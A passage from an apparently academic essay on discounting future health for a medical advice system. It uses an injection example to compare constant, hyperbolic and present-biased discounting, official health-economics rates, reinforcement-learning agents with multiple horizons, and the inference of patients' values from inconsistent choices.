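Keeler and Cretin thought they had a more compelling argument for equal rates, which does not require putting a price on a life. Suppose a health service discounts money at 3.5 per cent and health at zero, and a programme costs 100 for each QALY it produces. If the service delays the programme by a year, the QALY counts for as much as before, but its cost in today's money falls to 100/1.035, or 96.6. A ten-year delay reduces the cost to 70.9, and a thirty-year delay to 35.6. Delay always makes the programme look better, and the same calculation gives the same result a year later, so the service never starts the programme.

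The paradox depends on the programme remaining almost as effective after a delay. If waiting a year loses 5 per cent of the QALYs, the cost per QALY rises to 96.6/0.95, or 101.7, and the programme should start now. At these rates, delay looks better unless it loses more than about 3.4 per cent of the health gain each year. Raising the rate on health to 1.5 per cent while money stays at 3.5 does not help much, because the cost per discounted QALY still falls from 100 to 98.1 with the first year's delay.

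Economists had met a similar problem in the theory of saving. If people do not prefer present to future consumption and savings earn a positive return, it seems they should put off consumption forever. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Frederick and colleagues answer that it assumes people live forever and value extra consumption almost as much however much they already have. A similar reply can be made for health. A health service that must spend this year's budget this year cannot save the money for a century, and patients who need treatment today will not be alive to receive it then. A planner who compares whole plans will also see that never starting is the worst one.

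That reply removes the absurd conclusion but not the bias towards delay, since a planner with a fifty-year horizon would still be inclined to wait until near the end. A better defence of a lower rate on health appeals to the reason for it. Suppose again that the rate is lower because the value of a QALY grows by 2 per cent a year, and that the programme can run only once. Waiting a year saves 3.5 in interest on the 100, but loses about 1.5 per cent of the value of the QALY, because that value grows more slowly than invested money. Once a QALY is worth more than about 233, the loss exceeds the saving and the programme should start. It may therefore be better to delay a programme that is only just worth its cost, though not for ever, and it is not paradoxical to wait until the health it produces is worth more.

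A zero discount rate on health causes a different problem when benefits never end. Eradicating a disease prevents some illness every year afterward. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so even a small chance of eradication seems to justify spending everything on it. Strotz made a related objection to Ramsey's equal weights, which he thought became meaningless when a limited stock of goods had to serve endless generations. None of these difficulties arises for the patient deciding about an injection, because her life is finite.

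### The running example and the official rates

For a patient who is certain to live the 30 years, the injection is worth having at a yearly rate r if 3/(1 + r)^30 is greater than 1. The prevented harm is worth 1.92 units today at 1.5 per cent and 1.07 at 3.5 per cent. At 5 per cent it is worth only 0.69, so the system advises against the injection. The break-even rate is about 3.7 per cent.

If her survival is uncertain, the rate matters even more:

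| Yearly rate | Weight after 30 years | Prevented harm, if she lives | Chance of living 30 years at which the injection becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 0.64 | 1.92 | 52% |
| 3.5% | 0.36 | 1.07 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.69 | none |

The 40-year-old with a 0.8 chance of living another 30 years clearly benefits from the injection when later harms count as much as earlier ones. She should still have it at a yearly discount rate of 1.5 per cent, but not at 3.5 per cent.

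Official guidelines use all three positive rates. NICE applies 3.5 per cent to both costs and QALYs in its standard analysis, and allows 1.5 per cent for some treatments that restore people to near-full health for a long time when they would otherwise die or live in very poor health. Canada's drug assessment agency chose 1.5 per cent for both in its 2017 guidelines, while Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee has long used 5 per cent. Belgian guidelines set 3 per cent for costs and 1.5 per cent for health. A system that followed Canada's guidelines could therefore give a patient the opposite advice from one that followed Australia's.

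Britain's rate may also change soon. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) discusses a change in the social discount rate, which governments use to appraise public projects, and why the change matters for health policy. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* responds to a consultation on ministers' power to direct NICE about its cost-effectiveness threshold. It records several requests to extend that power to other methods, including the discount rate, but many other respondents objected to any political interference.

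Changing the rate brings back the inconsistency that Strotz wanted to avoid. Frederick and colleagues note that constant discounting keeps plans stable only if the person uses the same rate at every date. If a system used 5 per cent this year and 1.5 per cent next year, it would first advise our patient against the injection and then recommend it, though her prospects had hardly changed.

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates the years of healthy life that people lose to each disease and injury. Its early editions discounted future years of life at 3 per cent. The 2010 edition stopped discounting and also dropped age weights, which had counted a year of young adulthood for more than a year of infancy or old age. The researchers wanted to measure how much health people lose, separately from how much a society should value losses at different dates. Removing the discount greatly increases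 the estimated loss from deaths at young ages. Someone who dies with 60 years of life ahead of her loses about 28 years when they are discounted at 3 per cent, and all 60 when they are not. A government can accept the undiscounted estimate and still discount when it decides what to spend.

The discount rate especially affects the estimated value of vaccines, because the health service pays at once and the benefits can last a lifetime. Trotter and Edmunds evaluated vaccination against meningococcal C disease, which can kill children and young adults. With costs and life years both discounted at 6 per cent, the vaccine cost £15,710 per life year gained. With life years discounted at a lower rate than costs, it cost £3,845. Most of the difference arises because a child whose life the vaccine saves may live another seventy years, and the higher rate gives the later decades very little weight.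 A health service willing to pay £10,000 per life year would have bought the vaccine only if it used the lower rate for health, while one willing to pay £20,000 would have bought it in both cases.

The delay is longer still for vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which girls receive at about 12 to prevent cervical cancers that would mostly appear decades later. Suppose a programme costs £10,000 per undiscounted QALY and the QALYs arrive on average 38 years after the injection. The cost per discounted QALY is about £17,600 if the health service discounts health at 1.5 per cent a year, and £37,000 at 3.5 per cent. If its limit is £25,000 per discounted QALY, the service would fund the programme only at the lower rate.

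### Public budgets and a single patient

NICE's 3.5 per cent rate has the same origin as the British Treasury's general rate for public spending, which the Treasury built from three parts. Half a percentage point is pure time preference. One point allows for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's benefits. The remaining two points reflect expected growth in incomes, since an extra pound does less good to people who are richer.

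Little of this applies to advice for one patient. Her illness will not hurt less because the average income has doubled, and the Treasury leaves out the growth component when it discounts health, which gives a rate of 1.5 per cent. The component for the risk of catastrophe can also be left out, because that risk is a forecast and the running example has already fixed the probabilities. The remaining rate is half a per cent. At that rate, the prevented harm is worth 2.58 units, so the injection is clearly worth having.

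Even the half per cent rate needs a defence. Frederick and colleagues think the most compelling argument for a positive pure rate is Parfit's, that our ties to our later selves weaken with time. Frederick had already asked people how similar they were to themselves five years earlier and would be in five years, and estimated their discount rates from questions about money. He found no relation between the similarity ratings and the discount rates. This suggests that discount rates estimated from choices about money are a poor guide to how far people's ties to their later selves have weakened. It does not refute Parfit, whose claim was about what it is rational to care about.

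The economic arguments also weaken when the comparison doesn't involve money. A health service can invest a pound that it doesn't spend today, but a patient can't invest a day without soreness to get a longer period of health in 30 years. If the system discounts neither the soreness nor the illness, she gains nothing by delaying the injection for a year, because it will hurt just as much then. The postponement paradox arises from discounting health and money at different rates, so it gives no reason to discount her future health relative to her present health.

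The health service judges whether an injection is good value when it decides whether to offer it. A system that advises millions of publicly funded patients therefore doesn't need to follow the official rate to avoid recommending injections the service considers poor value. Suppose the service approves an injection even after discounting its future benefit at 5 per cent, because treating the illness would cost so much. If the system then discounts the patient's illness at 5 per cent again, it may advise her to refuse an injection that would cause her 1 unit of harm and spare her 3. The funding decision should account for the cost of treatment, but the system can compare the patient's own harms and benefits without a rate designed for public money.

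Strotz suggested trusting a person to weigh one future year against another, as long as neither was close. For example, he would have let a Mr Smith in the 1950s decide how much 1960 should count against 1970. He worried about decisions in which someone gains something immediately but loses more later. By that standard, a patient could sensibly decide today about an injection due in two years, but we should be more cautious about a refusal she makes just before the injection.

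## The case for a hyperbolic curve

When psychologists and economists measure how people value delayed rewards, they seldom find a constant discount rate. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. Typical answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years. The yearly discount rate implied by these answers, compounded continuously, falls as the wait gets longer, from 277 per cent for three months to 139 per cent for a year and 63 per cent for three years.

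George Ainslie, a psychologist who studied self-control, found that people also change their minds as rewards come closer. In his 1983 work with Varda Haendel, many people preferred $50 now to $100 in six months, but preferred $100 in nine months to $50 in three. Others still wanted the $50 at three months, but chose the $100 when the delays were 12 and 18 months. The excitement of getting money at once cannot explain this second group's switch, because they would have had to wait at least three months for any of these rewards.

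The formula D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) became standard in psychology through James Mazur's experiments with pigeons in 1987. He let a pigeon choose between a small portion of food after a fixed wait and a larger portion after a longer one, and adjusted the longer wait until the bird had no preference. If pigeons discounted at a constant rate, the two waits would always differ by the same number of seconds. Mazur found that the gap widened as both waits grew, as the hyperbolic formula implies.

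One could argue that a machine should discount hyperbolically because people do, or because the curve is a rational response to an uncertain future. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but it justifies less than it seems to.

### The injection now and ten years ahead

For the patient who is certain to live until the illness, if k is 0.1 a year, a harm 30 years off has a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The 3 units of illness then count as 0.75 today, which is less than the injection's harm of 1, so she refuses it.

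Now suppose she is planning an injection ten years ahead, which would prevent an illness 30 years after that. The soreness has a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The illness is 40 years away and has a weight of 0.2, so it counts as 0.6. Since 0.6 is more than 0.5, she agrees to the injection. After ten years, the comparison is again 0.75 against 1, and she refuses.

On this curve, she favours the injection when it is more than five years away and opposes it when it is closer. A system using the curve would book the injection when she was 40, for when she turned 50, then advise her to cancel at 45, although neither her health nor the injection had changed. A constant rate of 4.7 per cent also gives a weight of 0.25 after 30 years, but a system using it would advise against the injection however far away it was.

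Both the plan and the refusal come from the same curve, so the curve cannot tell a designer which of them to respect.

### Extra weight on the present

Economists more often use a simpler model, which David Laibson took up in 1997 from earlier work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. It puts all the extra impatience into the present moment:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for every later period

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor and β, a number below 1, measures present bias. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The person discounts at a constant rate between any two future dates, which makes the mathematics much easier.

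Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's example of a tax return shows how the model works. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of painful paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. If β is 0.7 and we ignore δ over so short a time, the two tasks count as 4.9 and 5.6 hours in February, so people prefer the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, while the eight hours still count as 5.6, so people put the job off. Anyone whose β is below seven-eighths would do the same.

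In the running example, suppose β is 0.7 and the yearly rate is 3.5 per cent. If the injection is due today, the illness counts as 0.75 times the soreness, the same as under the hyperbolic curve, and the patient refuses. If it is due tomorrow, β applies to both harms, the illness counts as about 1.07 times the soreness, and she agrees. Under the hyperbolic curve she turns against the injection five years before it is due, whereas under β and δ she does so only on the day itself.

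Some of Ainslie's volunteers changed their minds between the three-month and twelve-month choices. This does not fit the β-δ model, because β applied equally to everything they were offered. Doctors whose patients agree to appointments and then miss them may find the hyperbolic curve a better description.

### Putting it off until tomorrow

Present bias does the most damage when the patient can always wait another day. In this example, each day of delay removes 0.05 units of the protection the injection would give. β is still 0.7, and δ is 1, so only β reduces the weight of later harms.

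Having the injection today causes 1 unit of soreness. Having it tomorrow causes the same soreness and loses 0.05 units of protection, but because both harms come later, she counts them as 0.7 × 1.05, or 0.735, so tomorrow looks better. The next morning she makes the same comparison and puts the injection off again. She never decides against it, and on any of the first few mornings she would have it at once if the only alternative were never to have it. After 40 days, the injection would prevent only as much harm as it causes, so she has no reason left to have it. By never having it, she avoids 1 unit of soreness and loses 3 units of protection. She would have acted at once only if each day of delay lost more than about 0.43 units of protection.

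Economists call this patient naive, because every day she believes that she will act tomorrow. A sophisticated patient has the same β but foresees her own delays, so she works backwards from the last day on which she would accept the injection. That is day 31, when it would still prevent 1.45 units of harm, which she would count as 1.015 against the injection's immediate harm of 1. A day later she would count the benefit as 0.98 and refuse from then on. From day 23 to day 30 she would therefore wait for day 31. On day 22, waiting would mean losing 0.45 units of protection over nine days and still bearing the injection's harm of 1. She would count that total as 0.7 × 1.45 = 1.015, which is more than the harm of 1 from having the injection that day, so she would not wait. Repeating the argument gives days 13 and 4 as the earlier days on which she would act. If she starts on day 0, she has the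 injection on day 4 and loses only 0.2 units of protection.

She would do better still if she could commit herself in advance. On day 0, the discounted harm of an injection is 0.735 if she has it on day 1 and 0.84 if she has it on day 4, so she would welcome an appointment for day 1 that she could not cancel. The naive patient sees no need for a binding appointment.

Pigeons appear to learn this kind of foresight. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe experiments by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, and by Ainslie, in which a bird chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one and could switch before the early portion arrived. Pecking a third key removed the chance to switch. Few birds used that key in the early rounds, and those that came to use it regularly had mostly been ones that often switched from the large portion to the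 small one. The birds had many rounds to learn this. A patient who gets one offer of an injection against an illness 30 years away has no such practice, although someone who has missed several yearly flu injections might have some.

A patient may delay repeatedly without being in conflict with herself. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose discount factor changes at random from one period to the next. Each borrower plans for every possible discount factor and follows her plan, but she may overestimate how often she will be patient. If she is certain that she will be patient and never is, she behaves exactly like the naive borrower in the β-δ model.

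The two accounts call for different judgments about her welfare. Economists who use β and δ usually judge welfare by the preferences of a long-run self without the bias, and conclude that borrowers repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett's model has only one self, and they find that credit contracts often make people consume too late rather than too early. A patient who plans to have her injection on a day when she feels less impatient, and expects that day to come sooner than it will, has misjudged her own future mood. Her missed appointments would look the same under either account, so a system with no other data about her could not determine which one was true of her.

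### An unknown hazard

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) gives the best argument that a hyperbolic curve can be rational. A hazard is something that may stop a future outcome from happening, and the hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that it does. In the running example, the hazard might be the patient's death or the arrival of a cure, since the injection would then prevent nothing. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the illness still matters after t years is e^(−λt), which is an exponential curve.

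Often nobody knows λ. The sensible course then is to take the average of e^(−λt) over all the values λ might have, each weighted by its probability. Suppose low values are the most likely and the probabilities fall away exponentially, with a mean of k. Then

D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Every possible hazard gives an exponential curve, yet their average is exactly a hyperbola.

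To see why in a simpler case, suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent a year. Over the first year the averaged weight falls to 0.91, about the same as with a known rate of 10 per cent. After 30 years, a known rate of 10 per cent would leave a weight of 0.05, but the average is still 0.50, because the weight stays at 1 if the rate is zero and falls almost to zero if it is 20 per cent.

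Promises of money work similarly. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million because they doubt he will come back. If he instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a man who has not broken his promise by day 365 is unlikely to break it on day 366.

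This reasoning is a forecast and contains no pure time preference. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions leave out any dislike of waiting, so k measures only how risky the delay seems. In the running example, such a curve therefore belongs in p and leaves w at 1. A designer who also applied survival weights would count the risk of death twice.

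The exact hyperbola also depends on how unsure the designer is. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a more general formula. If the possible hazard rates have a mean of m and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves whose spread depends on a number n, then

D(t) = (1 + mt/n)^(−n)

Sozou's case is n = 1. Larger values of n mean less doubt about the hazard, and with no doubt at all the curve becomes exponential. The table keeps the mean hazard at 10 per cent a year and changes only the doubt:

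| Doubt about the hazard | Weight after 30 years | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (n = 0.5) | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Large (n = 1, the hyperbola) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Moderate (n = 2) | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The injection's harm is 1, so a system that is very uncertain about the hazard recommends it and the others do not, though all of them expect the same hazard on average. A designer who relies on this argument has to estimate the spread of the possible hazards as well as their mean. For the risk of death, actuaries know a good deal about both, and the average risk rises with age. Uncertainty about a particular patient's frailty works against this rise, because the frailest people die first and those who remain have lower risks than the group began with.

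### Why the doubt does not excuse the reversal

Suppose the patient who planned her injection ten years ahead has the doubts Sozou describes, with k at 0.1. Ten years later, she is still alive and no cure has appeared. This is evidence that the hazard rate is low, because a low rate made her more likely to get through those ten years.

She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each λ by e^(−10λ), the chance of ten uneventful years at that rate. The result has the same exponential shape, but its mean is now 0.1/(1 + 0.1 × 10), or 0.05. The weight of an illness 30 years off is 1/(1 + 0.05 × 30), or 0.4. The prevented harm is worth 1.2 against 1, so she keeps to her plan.

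This is not a coincidence. When she made the plan, she compared 0.6 with 0.5, a ratio of 1.2, and her revised curve gives the same ratio. Uncertain hazards therefore justify the hyperbolic curve, but they don't justify reversing the plan. If she changes her mind, it is in the opposite direction. Someone who refuses the injection today, when the comparison is 0.75 against 1, would accept it after ten uneventful years.

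Dasgupta and Maskin illustrated this objection to Sozou with the tax return. Someone decides in February to do her return on 1 April. By late March, Congress has not repealed the tax laws and her accountant brother-in-law has not offered to help. The chance of either now looks smaller than it did, so she should be more determined than before not to wait until 15 April. They conclude that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses. Sozou compares separate decisions made at the same time, some about the near future and some about the far future, while O'Donoghue and Rabin compare one decision at two different times.

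A system that still set k at 0.1 after ten uneventful years would be ignoring the evidence from those years. Strotz proved that when a discount curve starts afresh every day, people keep to their plans only if the curve is exponential. The hyperbola that comes from uncertainty does not start afresh, because k falls with each uneventful year.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain real reversals by assuming uncertainty about when an outcome will arrive, rather than whether it will. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries make a bigger meal but are expected to ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat everything first.

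Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crows have a daily hazard rate of 10 per cent. The raspberries are due on day 5, with a 20 per cent chance of ripening earlier, and the blackberries on day 10, with a 40 per cent chance, both spread evenly over the days before. If a blackberry meal is worth 1.45 raspberry meals, the bird at first values the blackberries at 0.69 and the raspberries at 0.64, so it watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened before day 5, much of the chance of early blackberries has gone. On day 5 the raspberries are worth 1 and the blackberries 0.94, so the bird is better off switching to the raspberries.

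The same argument applies to harms, so it can explain the delayed tax return. But the reversal is sensible only when early arrival is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution gave animals urges suited to the average case, and that these urges mislead them when the dates are fixed, as in the pigeon experiments. Their account gives an engineer no reason to copy these urges, because a machine can look up the date of an appointment and estimate how likely an illness is to come early. On their account, an animal that could observe such probabilities would not need the urges either.

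### A learning agent with a hyperbolic curve

Machines that learn from rewards usually discount exponentially for a practical reason. Their step-by-step calculation multiplies the value of what follows by the same factor, γ, at every step. A hyperbolic curve has no such fixed factor.

Fedus and colleagues solved this problem by averaging over many discount factors, in effect implementing Sozou's derivation. The average of γ over all values between 0 and 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3 and the average of γ³ is 1/4. These are the hyperbolic weights for delays of one, two and three steps when k = 1. For other values of k, only the weighting of the average changes. The agent uses one neural network to learn a separate value for each of a limited number of discount factors, then approximates the hyperbolic value with a weighted sum.

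Fedus and colleagues first tested hyperbolic discounting in a small artificial world where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, so path 4 takes 16 steps and gives a reward of 4. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting in a world without danger. The researchers then compared its estimates of each path's value with the true average rewards in a world where each attempt had its own hidden risk of death per step. The hyperbolic agent's mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.566 for the best of the single discount factors they tried.

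The hyperbolic agent's advantage was smaller when its assumptions were wrong. Its error rose to 0.493 when k was set to twice its true value. When k was set to half its true value, the error rose to 0.814, which was worse than the best exponential agent's. When the hidden risks came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 misjudged what the paths were worth but still chose the right one.

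Preference reversals cannot appear in this world, because the agent chooses only once. In a longer task, an agent that applies the same curve from each new position fails to update its estimate of the hazard after surviving so far. The design could in principle correct this by multiplying the agent's weight on each discount factor γ by γ^s after s safe steps and rescaling the weights, as Bayes' rule requires. This would move the average towards the more patient values.

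Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong learning program of the time, and improved its results in 14 of 19 Atari games. They then built a version that learned values for many discount factors but chose actions using only one, as in ordinary exponential discounting. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The gain came from learning over many horizons at once. Acting hyperbolically added nothing measurable, perhaps because these games contain very little of the hidden risk that would make the curve useful.

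Later work has built on the use of many horizons rather than on the hyperbola. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn how much weight to put on each discount factor in each situation. They cite recent studies suggesting that different dopamine neurons also track value over different timescales. Their agent moved through three tasks in small grid worlds: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal, and fetching a large prize before it disappeared. In the third task, it found the large prize in all ten runs, but it was less reliable at collecting the small rewards that remained, and in five runs it favoured discount factors that did worse. The agent learns its weights by aiming at the undiscounted total reward, so the discount factors are there to help it learn, not because later rewards matter less.

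One of their examples shows a risk of choosing γ by trial and error. An agent can take 10 points immediately, or it can get nothing at first, then gain 50 points, and then lose 50 one step later. Without discounting, the second option is worth nothing, so the agent takes the 10. With γ below about 0.28, it also takes the 10, because it gives little weight to later rewards. Between about 0.28 and 0.72, it chooses the second option, because it gives enough weight to the gain of 50 but less to the loss that follows. Raising a low γ somewhat can therefore lead an agent into a delayed harm that it would otherwise have avoided.

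### How well the curve fits

Tannira and Bettencourt combine these arguments into one rule. A person should wait for a reward as long as it grows faster than she discounts it, and put off a harm as long as it grows more slowly than she discounts it. If the harm always grows more slowly, she postpones it forever, as a government might with a mounting debt.

Postponement is odder with a hyperbolic curve, because the patient sets a date and then keeps moving it. Suppose an operation would do 1 unit of harm this year and about 2 per cent more for every year of delay. With k at 0.1, the patient's discount rate starts at 10 per cent and falls to 2 per cent after 40 years, so her best plan is to have the operation in 40 years' time. If she still uses a k of 0.1 next year, the best date will again be 40 years away, and the same will happen every year after that. If she instead lowers k over time,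 as Sozou's argument requires, the best date stays where she first put it.

Tannira and Bettencourt argue that many apparent oddities of human choice, including hyperbolic discounting, can be rational responses to hazards and to the way rewards grow. They acknowledge that they have not derived β-δ present bias. The risk of death alone also cannot explain ordinary impatience, because it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers measure. They think other disadvantages of waiting explain the difference, but they do not test this on data.

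There are also doubts about whether people discount hyperbolically. The answers in Thaler's study do not fit a single hyperbola. The three-month answer implies a k of 4 a year, the one-year answer 3 and the three-year answer 1.9. This may be partly because the sums grew with the delay, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

The psychologist Daniel Read suggested that the length of an interval matters more than how far away it is. People discount more in total when a researcher divides a long delay into short pieces, so short delays produce high yearly discount rates whenever they start. That would explain answers like those Thaler collected, in which every delay started immediately and only the length varied, without implying that people change their minds as a date approaches. Other researchers think that people treat two distant dates as much the same and choose the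 larger sum. Dasgupta and Maskin report the economist Ariel Rubinstein's warning that many observed choices are consistent with several kinds of preference.

The evidence is also narrow. Critics have pointed out that many studies relied on university students, and people differ widely. Most of the classic experiments offered money or food, so they do not show that people discount illness and pain along the same curve. The same caution applies to the hyperbolic curves researchers have fitted to language models' answers.

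Tannira and Bettencourt add that a person's discount rate is hard to identify from her choices, and that measured rates only weakly predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Someone who refuses a larger, later sum may be impatient, but she may also expect prices to rise, doubt that the money will come, or be too poor to wait. If a system estimated a patient's k from questions about money and used it to weigh her illness, these other reasons would also affect the decision about an injection, where most of them do not apply.

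## The case for following the patient's own time preferences

A designer could have the system use whatever weight the patient herself gives to later harms, instead of choosing a discount curve for her. For someone certain to live the 30 years, the injection breaks even at a yearly discount rate of about 3.7 per cent, so the system would recommend it to a patient who discounts at 2 per cent and advise against it for one who discounts at 6 per cent. Defenders of this view think two patients with identical medical records should get opposite advice when their time preferences differ in this way.

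### Why the weights might be hers to set

Doctors know more than their patients about how likely an illness is and how bad it would be. But medical evidence cannot settle the value of w, so doctors have no such advantage in choosing it. A doctor who applies his own discount rate is presenting a personal opinion as a medical one.

The law of informed consent also supports following the patient's own time preferences. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, partly because the obstetrician expected women who knew of the risk to ask for a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if they should know that this particular patient would. A system that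 discounts the illness at 5 per cent and tells the patient only that the injection isn't worthwhile makes a similar decision for her. She should at least be shown the harms of both the injection and the illness, and when each would occur, before anyone weighs them.

However, autonomy alone doesn't show that the advice must use her weights. The system could set w at 1, tell her that the injection is clearly worth having, and still cancel it when she asks, because her right to refuse doesn't depend on how the system weighs the harms. The case for using her weights also needs the claim that advice should help her pursue what she cares about. Parfit would object that her later self gets no say. Perhaps she should choose which question the system answers. "What would be best for me?" calls for equal weights, on Parfit's account, while "What should I do, given what I care about?" calls for hers.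 The system can also answer both questions, as long as it keeps the answers separate.

### A patient who wants to cancel

The second question has no clear answer when the patient's preferences reverse. For example, the earlier patient with present bias has a β of 0.7 and a yearly discount rate of 3.5 per cent. Last month, she weighed the illness at 1.07 times the soreness, so she booked the injection for today. This morning she weighs the illness at 0.75 times the soreness and wants to cancel.

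When a patient changes her mind about an injection, the system should first ask her why. She may have a new reason, such as a fever or a friend's bad reaction. Economists have proposed several ways to decide which of her preferences counts when she has learned nothing new and the injection is simply closer in time.

Suppose a patient booked an injection last month but refuses it this morning. One option is to follow her current choice. She must consent at the time of the injection, so nobody may inject her just because she booked it last month. She may also understand her fear of needles better now than she did when she was calm. But next week, when the soreness would have been over, she may wish she had gone ahead. It is hard to see why this morning's preference should outrank both last month's and next week's.

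Another is to follow the plan she made in advance. When she booked, neither harm was close, so she could compare them with some detachment, which is why Strotz trusted people to weigh one future year against another. The difficulty is to say how far in advance. With β and δ it makes no difference, since any delay at all gives the same ratio of 1.07. With a hyperbolic curve, the ratio keeps rising towards 3 as the injection recedes. A designer who looked far enough ahead would end up close to equal weights. (A hyperbola fits this particular patient badly, though. For her to accept the injection a month ahead and refuse it on the day, k would have to lie between 0.0667 and 0.0670.)

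O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a person's welfare by her long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1 and keeping δ. They ask how she would weigh the harms from a point before any of them was immediate. The illness then counts as 1.07 times the soreness, so she should have the injection. This agrees with her plan, but the long-run criterion and the plan can differ. Suppose booking had required a tedious form that immediately caused her 0.06 units of harm. The injection's net benefit is 0.07 units, but she would have counted it as only 0.05 when booking, so she would never have filled in the form. She would have had no plan to follow, yet by the long-run criterion she should have booked.

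This criterion is disputed because it treats β as an error and δ as a taste. One argument for doing so is that the patient agrees with the 1.07 at every earlier time and disagrees only when she faces the needle. One argument against is that she always decides at some present moment, so nobody occupies the long-run point of view. A designer who thinks β is an error because it favours a harm merely for its date should also count the 3.5 per cent as an error, which leads back to w = 1.

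Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. One option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, in any of the circumstances the analyst counts. Our patient chose the injection last month and refuses it today, so the rule gives no verdict. It does give one when the illness is much worse or much milder:

| Criterion | Illness of 2.5 units | Illness of 3 units | Illness of 5 units |
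|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at the moment | Cancel | Cancel | Have it |
| Plan made in advance | Don't book | Have it | Have it |
| Long-run preferences (β = 1) | Don't book | Have it | Have it |
| Unambiguous choices only | Don't book | No verdict | Have it |

The criteria disagree only when the illness is between about 2.8 and 4.0 units. Outside that range, a system can follow the patient's preferences without deciding which of them are authoritative.

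Bernheim and Rangel's rule also gives a system some grounds for acting against procrastination. If the only options are to have the injection at once or never, the naive patient who kept putting it off chooses to have it, both in advance and on each of the first mornings. A system can therefore warn her that "next week" has already passed three times without the injection, and it does not have to take sides between her present and future selves.

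The rule lets analysts discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as when the patient cancels because she has read that the injection causes the illness. But an analyst who discards her cancellation merely because she is present-biased is in effect using O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion.

### Working back from choices to values

All of this assumes that the system knows β, δ and how much the patient dislikes needles, but it would usually have to infer these from her behavior. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose what is best for them apart from random mistakes, and looks for the values that would make their choices sensible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out how this fails for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could accurately predict when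 this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

They instead model the person as a planner with particular flaws. The planner discounts hyperbolically, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(α × expected utility)

where a higher α means fewer random slips. The planner may be naive or sophisticated about her own future choices, and may also have false beliefs. The program considers many combinations of values, beliefs, k, α and type of planner, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is, given the actions it has observed.

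Evans and colleagues tested this on people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close and disappointing afterwards. Alice sets off for the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The program infers either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests that she foresaw the temptation.

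In another test, the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program put the probability that the person really preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed these walks to 50 people, 27 (54 per cent) thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error includes an even split, though Evans and colleagues present the result as agreement with the program. They had no independent record of what the walker valued, so the experiment compares the program with human guesses. They list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

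In their other experiments, people's explanations depended heavily on background knowledge. The 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, and knew that the walker had accurate information, rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had not seen those visits and did not know whether the walker's information was accurate, more often explained the walks by a false belief or a plain preference, such as liking one doughnut shop better than the other. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

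The same ambiguity arises with the injection. A patient who refuses it today may have present bias, or she may discount at a constant 5 per cent, or she may discount at 3.5 per cent and dislike needles so much that the injection does her 1.2 units of harm. To tell these explanations apart, a system needs information about her other choices. Suppose it can also observe whether she would take a nauseating pill that does 1 unit of harm today and gives the same protection, and whether she would have a different injection today that prevents 1.1 units of illness next month.

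| Patient | Injection today | Injection in a month | Pill today | Injection against next month's illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Refuses | Agrees | Refuses | Refuses |
| Steep constant discounting | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |
| Strong dislike of needles | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees | Refuses |

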